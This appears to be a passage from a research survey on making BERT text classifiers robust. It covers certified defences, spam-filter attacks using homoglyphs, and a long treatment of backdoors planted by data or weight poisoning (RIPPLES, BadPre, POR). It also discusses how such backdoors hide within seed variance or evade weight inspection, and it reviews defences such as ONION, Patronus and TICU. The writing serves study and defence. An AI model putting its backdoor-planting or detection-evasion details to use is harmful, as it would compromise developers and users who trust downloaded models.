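The accuracies under attack given so far are upper limits, because a better attack might lower them. A certified defence proves that no permitted edit can change a given prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of examples that the model classifies correctly and for which this proof holds, so it is a lower limit on accuracy under any permitted attack. RobEn's 80.7% on SST-2 is a certified accuracy that covers every misspelling its rules allow.

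**Interval bounds.** One way to prove robustness is to replace each number in an input vector with a range that covers all permitted substitutes, and then compute the range of every later number, layer by layer. Suppose the "positive" score minus the "negative" score is 2a − b, where a can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest possible difference is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, which is above zero, so no permitted substitution can flip the prediction.

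The ranges from interval arithmetic always contain the true values but are often too wide, because the method doesn't track how numbers depend on each other. If two scores both equal x, and x lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1, which is too wide to show that the scores are equal. This extra width builds up over many layers, and self-attention adds to it by multiplying uncertain numbers together.

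Li and colleagues list work by Shi and colleagues (2020) as the Transformer version of this approach. Methods of this type have to follow the model's exact structure, so each kind of layer needs a new derivation. *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (2022) cites the same work to support the claim that certified training scales poorly to complex networks, which makes it hard to apply to a 12-layer model like BERT.

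**Randomised smoothing**, which takes a vote over random variants of the input, can also provide a guarantee, and it works with any classifier. Suppose a RanMASK-style defence hides 18 words of a 20-word review at random and classifies the two that remain. There are 190 possible pairs of visible words. If an attacker replaces one word, only the 19 pairs containing it are affected. The other 171 stay the same, so their votes cannot change.

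In general, with n words of which k stay visible, altering r words can affect at most this share of the variants:

1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. Suppose that 80% of the variants of the original review vote for the correct label. The table assumes the worst, that every affected variant had voted correctly and now votes wrongly.

| Words altered | Variants affected (%) | Correct votes left, at worst (%) | Prediction guaranteed? |
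|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 70.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 19.5 | 60.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 28.4 | 51.6 | Yes |
| 4 | 36.8 | 43.2 | No |

In practice, a system checks only a sample of the variants. If 80 of 100 sampled variants are classified correctly, the true share across all variants could be as low as about 72%. At that level, the guarantee covers two altered words but not three.

By the same formula, if RanMASK hides only one word in 20, a replaced word is visible in 95% of the variants. An attacker could in principle change the votes of all those variants, so no guarantee is possible. Yet in the voting results, this light masking gave much higher accuracy under TextFooler than hiding 90% of the words. Its strength against that attack came from the missing feedback. Hiding 90% of the words makes guarantees possible but lowers clean accuracy on AG News by almost three points.

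SAFER's guarantee depends on how much the synonym lists of the original word and its substitute overlap. Suppose the defence replaces each word with a random choice from a list of ten, and the attacker swaps in a word whose list shares eight of those ten. Eight of the ten choices are then as likely as before, so the swap can change the vote by at most 20 percentage points. This limit does not apply to a word from outside the defender's lists. According to Li and colleagues, every certified defence they reviewed except RanMASK assumes that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms.

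RanMASK's guarantee covers any word replacement, including a misspelling, but not an inserted or deleted word. Covering every replacement is a weakness when one changes the correct label, as when "bad" replaces "good" in a review. A system that labels the original review correctly and guarantees that prediction against any single replacement will mislabel the new review. On CoLA, where one word often decides the label, such a guarantee would be mostly harmful.

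### Attacks that the defender did not expect

Researchers usually test a defence on the kind of attack it was built for. *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* is a partial exception. It introduces FLAT, which learns how important each word is to the model and penalises differences in importance between a word and its replacement synonym. BERT and three other models trained with FLAT also did better than the baselines on kinds of adversarial examples not used in training.

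Two studies from 2026 examine the question more directly, though neither uses GLUE. The first, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026), tested filters for text-message spam. Some of the attacks misspelled common spam words by one character. Others inserted invisible characters or used homoglyphs, which are lookalike letters from another script, such as the Cyrillic "а" for the Latin "a". The researchers sent altered messages between phones and confirmed that the invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact.

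They then added attacked messages to the training data of their own filters and tested the filters on attacks left out of training. Robustness carried over almost completely to other edits of the same type but dropped sharply against homoglyphs. Training on "fre" and "ferr" for "free" does not prepare a filter for a Cyrillic letter, which gives the tokeniser a character that is rare in English text.

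Salman and colleagues took the messages for adversarial training from their test set, so the filters may have seen altered versions of some test messages. This could make the filters look more resistant than they are to the types of attack used in training, but it would not explain the failure on homoglyphs.

Their proposed remedy combines adversarial training with several filters that differ in architecture and tokeniser, and marks a message as spam if any one of them does. An attacker then has to fool every filter at once. The combination also raises more false alarms, because it wrongly flags every legitimate message that any member flags. Of the ready-made BERT filters they tested, one wrongly flagged 0.2% of legitimate messages and another 13.0%, so any combination that includes the second will wrongly flag at least 13.0%. The ready-made BERT filters also missed between 10% and 26% of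 ordinary spam before anyone attacked them.

The second study, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026), covers models that score text, such as search systems that rank passages by relevance. An attack succeeds if it makes an irrelevant passage outrank a relevant one, a clear test of failure that doesn't require relabelling the edited text. The researchers compared training on embedding shifts, simple character and word edits, gradient-guided token swaps, and inserted sentences or queries.

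Training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others. Training against word swaps or embedding shifts did not protect well against inserted text. Combining the methods made models more robust, sometimes more so than training only on the attack being tested, and also improved performance on clean text. These results come from tasks other than GLUE classification, but BERT is also vulnerable to inserted text. The AdvGLUE distractions, which add text without changing existing words, were among the attacks that hurt it most.

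Tamber and colleagues also found that weak attacks can make a model look more robust than it is. Their search for harmful edits tests up to 256 candidates at each of up to 512 steps, or up to about 131,000 for one text. TextFooler averaged 166 queries per film-review sentence, so a defence that withstands it may still fail against a longer search.

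## Backdoors planted before or during fine-tuning

The attacks described so far alter the text given to a finished classifier. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or pretrained weights beforehand, so that the classifier malfunctions only on text containing a chosen trigger, such as a rare string of letters. The same trigger works on almost any text, so the attacker does not need to search for a weakness in each sentence.

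In data poisoning, the attacker adds mislabeled examples containing the trigger to a training set that someone else will use. In weight poisoning, the attacker publishes a pretrained model with the backdoor already in its weights, and a developer downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean data. BERT users are exposed to weight poisoning because few pretrain their own model.

The planted behaviour often survives fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) explain in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that fine-tuning changes a word's vector mainly when the word appears in the training text, and a rare trigger hardly ever does.

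### How a backdoor hides behind clean accuracy

GLUE's evaluation text contains no triggers, so a GLUE score can reveal a backdoor only if planting it also harmed the model's ordinary performance. Studies therefore report clean accuracy together with a trigger success rate. When the attacker wants a particular label, this is

trigger success rate = (examples with another true label that get the attacker's label once the trigger is present) / (all examples with another true label).

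Unlike the attack success rate, this rate counts examples that the model already got wrong. A clean classifier therefore scores above zero, and a defence can at best bring the rate down to the clean classifier's score.

A backdoor can lower clean accuracy by less than the variation between seeds. Suppose five runs of clean BERT with different seeds get 331, 333, 336, 338 and 340 of MRPC's 408 development pairs right, a standard deviation of 3.6 pairs. If a poisoned model loses three pairs on average, a typical run gets about 333 right, the same as one of the clean runs. With m runs of each model, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 3.6 × √(2/m) pairs. A developer would need about 12 runs of each for a three-pair loss to exceed 1.96 standard errors, and few would do that for a model they had no reason to suspect.

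### Poisoned weights on SST-2

Kurita and colleagues poisoned BERT-base so that a trigger would make it classify any review as positive. In one setting the attacker had the SST-2 training data, and in another only a related dataset, such as IMDB. Their method, RIPPLES, discourages changes that later fine-tuning would undo and gives the trigger words initial embeddings typical of positive words. They compared it with training on poisoned examples alone.

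After poisoning, each model was fine-tuned on clean SST-2 data, once with a common recipe and once with a higher learning rate and smaller batches. Each table cell shows clean accuracy, then the trigger success rate, both in percent.

| Poisoning method and data | Common recipe | Higher learning rate, smaller batches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9 / 4.2 | 90.9 / 6.3 |
| Simple, SST-2 | 91.5 / 100 | 89.5 / 39.5 |
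| RIPPLES, SST-2 | 92.3 / 100 | 90.7 / 63.1 |
| Simple, IMDB | 83.1 / 14.5 | 76.6 / 10.3 |
| RIPPLES, IMDB | 92.2 / 100 | 90.1 / 52.8 |

With the common recipe, RIPPLES lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points, or about five of the 872 development sentences, when the attacker had the SST-2 data. The trigger worked every time. Inserting "cf" into a negative review about a "lifeless movie" raised the model's confidence in "positive" from 0.10% to 100%. Simple poisoning with IMDB data was much less successful and lowered accuracy by ten points, which a developer would probably have noticed.

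The harsher training settings weakened the backdoor, mostly through the higher learning rate. Raising the learning rate alone reduced the RIPPLES success rate to 65.0%, while using smaller batches alone left it at 99.7%. But this protection also lowered the clean model's accuracy by two points, and the RIPPLES triggers still worked more than half the time.

A trigger can look ordinary. When Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies as triggers, the success rate was again 100%, with a clean accuracy of 92%. On spam detection, RIPPLES succeeded only about 60% of the time. Kurita and colleagues suggest that spam emails contain such strong signs of spam that a trigger is less able to override them.

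### BadPre on the GLUE tasks

RIPPLES needs a target task, but in *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) poisoned BERT-base without choosing one. They continued pretraining it to predict masked words, but taught it to predict a random word whenever the sentence contained a trigger. *UOR* (2023) points out that this disrupts the model's performance without steering it to a chosen label.

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean GLUE data. The next table compares it with ordinary BERT, on clean text and on text with a trigger inserted. For MRPC and QNLI, the trigger is in the first text of the pair. Placing it in the second text gave almost the same results.

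| Task and metric | Ordinary BERT, clean text | Poisoned BERT, clean text | Ordinary BERT, trigger | Poisoned BERT, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, accuracy (%) / F1 × 100 | 82.4 / 88.0 | 81.6 / 87.5 | 81.4 / 87.3 | 31.6 / 0 |
| CoLA, MCC × 100 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 32.3 | 0 |
| SST-2, accuracy (%) | 91.7 | 92.4 | 92.2 | 51.3 |
| QNLI, accuracy (%) | 91.2 | 90.5 | 90.1 | 50.5 |

On clean text, the largest loss among these tasks is under one point, and the poisoned model does slightly better than ordinary BERT on SST-2. The poisoned scores are averages over three seeds, but Chen and colleagues do not report the spread. RTE, a small task whose scores vary widely between seeds, had the largest drop overall, from 65.7% to 60.7%.

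On MRPC, an F1 of zero means that the model recognised no paraphrases, and the accuracy of 31.6% equals the share of pairs that are not paraphrases, so the model evidently answered "not equivalent" every time. The SST-2 and QNLI scores, close to 50%, would also fit a nearly constant answer. An accuracy of 50% therefore understates the harm to one label, since the trigger may break every prediction for that label and none for the other. A constant answer also limits the attacker, who on MRPC can hide a paraphrase but cannot make two unrelated sentences look equivalent.

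On CoLA, the edit again changes the correct label, because inserting a meaningless word makes most acceptable sentences unacceptable. Even ordinary BERT's MCC drops to 32.3. The poisoned model's MCC is zero, which is also the score for giving every sentence the same label. If the model labelled every altered sentence "unacceptable", most of its answers were correct, although Chen and colleagues describe its score as worse than random guessing.

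The planted behaviour survived fine-tuning on datasets much larger than MRPC, including QNLI and the still larger QQP and MNLI. On QQP, a trigger in the first question reduced the poisoned model's accuracy to 54.3%, compared with 86.6% for ordinary BERT on the same text. On MNLI, the poisoned model scored 33.0%, no better than guessing, while ordinary BERT scored 83.9%.

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) describes POR, an attack that trains BERT to give nearly the same CLS vector to any text containing a given trigger. The classification layer added for fine-tuning then gives all those texts the same label, regardless of their other content. The attacker cannot know in advance which label that will be, but several triggers with different vectors are likely to produce several labels. The triggers became less effective as the fine-tuning set grew from 1,000 to 512,000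 examples.

The same study counted how many copies of a trigger were needed to change a prediction. RIPPLES triggers planted for SST-2 needed one copy on SST-2, but an average of 4.0 on the longer IMDB reviews and 6.3 on abusive tweet detection. POR triggers needed 1.0 on SST-2, 1.5 on IMDB and 1.1 on the tweets. A backdoor made for one task can therefore seem weak on another but still work when the trigger is repeated.

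### Filtering suspicious words

A rare trigger usually makes a sentence less fluent. ONION, a defence by Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, uses this to remove triggers before the classifier sees the text. It relies on perplexity, a number that is high when a language model, here GPT-2, finds a text hard to predict. Let p₀ be the perplexity of the whole sentence and pᵢ its perplexity without word i. The word's suspicion score is

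fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.

Suppose that "I really love cf this 3D movie" has a perplexity of 800, which falls to 150 without "cf" and to 790 without "movie". Each word's score is the drop in perplexity when it is removed, so "cf" scores 650 and "movie" scores 10. A threshold between these scores removes "cf" and keeps "movie".

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on BERT classifiers for SST-2, some immediately after poisoning and others after further fine-tuning on clean data. Each cell gives the trigger success rate in percent, first without ONION and then with it.

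| Trigger | Immediately after poisoning | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word, simple poisoning | 100 / 38.1 | 99.9 / 62.7 |
| Common word, simple poisoning | 93.3 / 38.6 | 65.6 / 20.4 |
| Rare word, RIPPLES | – | 100 / 62.3 |
| Inserted sentence | 100 / 75.6 | 99.5 / 65.3 |

Without ONION, clean fine-tuning hardly affected the rare-word triggers but weakened the common-word ones, as expected from the word-frequency explanation. With ONION, rare-word triggers still succeeded more than 60% of the time after fine-tuning.

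Qi and colleagues also examined which sentences still got the attacker's label after ONION was applied, using rare-word triggers and testing immediately after poisoning. ONION missed the trigger in 222 of 912 sentences, and the classifier gave all 222 the attacker's label. ONION removed the trigger from the other 690, but the classifier still gave 18% of them the attacker's label. Some of those are probably ordinary errors, since the classifier also makes mistakes on clean text.

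A trigger made of several words is harder for ONION to catch because removing any one of them leaves the others, so perplexity may hardly fall. Chen and colleagues found that ONION restored accuracy on SST-2, QQP and QNLI when the text contained one BadPre trigger, but missed most cases with two. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that, with ONION filtering BERT's input on SST-2, rare-word triggers succeeded less than 20% of the time but inserted sentences succeeded at least 75% of the time.

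The trigger can also be a sentence structure, so no single word is abnormal. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) says ONION is weak against such attacks because it relies on abnormal words.

RAP, another filter, tests the classifier's prediction instead of the text's fluency. According to *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), it adds a word chosen to lower the classifier's confidence on clean text. If the confidence barely changes, a trigger may be controlling the prediction. A trigger weak enough to let the rest of the text affect the prediction would presumably be harder to detect this way.

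### Inspecting the model

A developer can compare a downloaded file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the original publisher lists. This detects a tampered copy but not a backdoor the publisher planted.

Kurita and colleagues proposed finding triggers by inserting each vocabulary word into sample texts and looking for rare words that nearly always produce the same label. The planted words stood out clearly on SST-2 but were harder to separate from ordinary words on spam, where the attack was weaker. Testing 30,000 words on 100 texts takes 3 million predictions, which is manageable, but testing every pair of words would take about 45 billion.

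*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces this exhaustive search with one guided by gradients. It looks for words that push BERT's output vectors far from their usual position and close to each other, as POR-type triggers do. In ordinary BERT, a text with an inserted trigger word had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the original text. In a backdoored BERT, the similarity was 0.08, while different texts with the same trigger had a similarity of 0.99 to each other.

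It flagged all 60 backdoored BERT models in the main detection test, which required finding only one trigger. Finding every trigger was harder. Across 15 pretrained models, its most thorough search recovered nearly all single-token triggers but only 77% to 86% of whole-word triggers, which a tokeniser may split into several pieces. The search looks for words, so it does not cover backdoors triggered by sentence structure.

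*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to find a trigger without running the model. The method compares the suspect weights with a trusted reference and ranks tokens by how unusual the differences are relative to a set of clean fine-tuned models. The top-ranked token is often part of the trigger. The experiments used vocabularies of at least 49,152 tokens, which are larger than BERT's, so the results do not apply directly to BERT. An attacker who knows about the test can suppress the differences it detects without weakening the backdoor.

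### Removing the backdoor

Once Patronus has found the triggers, the developer can insert them into training texts with the correct labels and fine-tune the model to ignore them. Zhao and colleagues compared this with other defences on BERT classifiers for SST-2. NeuBA, from *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021), links triggers to preset output vectors, as POR does. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then the trigger success rate, in percent. BERT without a backdoor scored 92.7 / 8.0.

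| Defence | NeuBA | POR (second version) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 / 75.9 | 91.9 / 99.6 |
| ONION | 79.1 / 45.0 | 78.9 / 58.0 |
| Pruning | 91.3 / 14.6 | 91.2 / 59.9 |
| Resetting some weights | 91.2 / 39.7 | 92.1 / 99.5 |
| Recipe | 90.8 / 14.0 | 90.9 / 18.2 |
| X-GRAAD | 91.9 / 57.5 | 90.8 / 90.5 |
| Patronus, fine-tuning with triggers | 91.9 / 10.1 | 91.6 / 10.2 |

Pruning removes parts of the network that seem unimportant for the task. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* recommends combining it with fine-tuning, and it worked fairly well against NeuBA here, but POR still succeeded 60% of the time. Patronus brought the success rates of both attacks close to the rate for clean BERT. Zhao and colleagues did not include BadPre, which sets no fixed output vector for the search to exploit.

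ONION lowered clean accuracy by about 13 points in this comparison, while Qi and colleagues found a drop of one or two points on SST-2. A stricter threshold, which would remove more ordinary words, could explain the difference.

A low trigger success rate can also be misleading. Gradient ascent, a common way to remove a backdoor, trains the model away from giving poisoned examples the attacker's label. If that label is "positive" and the only other label is "negative", the trigger may remain active but cause "negative" predictions instead. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) therefore also measures accuracy after adding the trigger to every test sentence, including the positive ones.

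Their own method, TICU, trains the model to give the same prediction and similar internal vectors with and without the trigger. The table compares it with robust gradient ascent, the strongest alternative for these BERT classifiers, on SST-2's original 6,920 training sentences. Each method's cells give the trigger success rate, then accuracy with the trigger present, both in percent. The last column gives accuracy on the same text for a model trained only on clean data.

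| Trigger | Robust gradient ascent | TICU | Clean model, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 7.2 / 89.6 | 9.5 / 92.0 | 91.2 |
| Inserted phrase | 3.6 / 84.9 | 11.5 / 90.4 | 89.4 |
| Sentence structure | 28.2 / 73.8 | 32.6 / 73.9 | 74.8 |

For the inserted phrase, robust gradient ascent has the lower success rate but is 4.5 points less accurate than the clean model. If half the test sentences are positive, its errors on them must come to about

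2 × 15.1% − 3.6% = 27%.

The phrase no longer turns negative reviews positive, but it now appears to turn many positive ones negative. The same calculation gives about 8% for TICU.

Sentence-structure triggers seem to resist both methods, but even the clean model reaches only 74.8% on those sentences. The attack rewrites each review with SCPN, the paraphrasing network that AdvGLUE also uses, so much of the remaining error probably comes from clumsy rewriting.

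TICU first has to find poisoned examples in the training data and work out the trigger from them. Chapagain and colleagues did not measure how accurate this step was. A developer who downloads poisoned weights and fine-tunes them on clean data has no such examples, and would need a method such as Patronus that recovers the trigger from the model itself.
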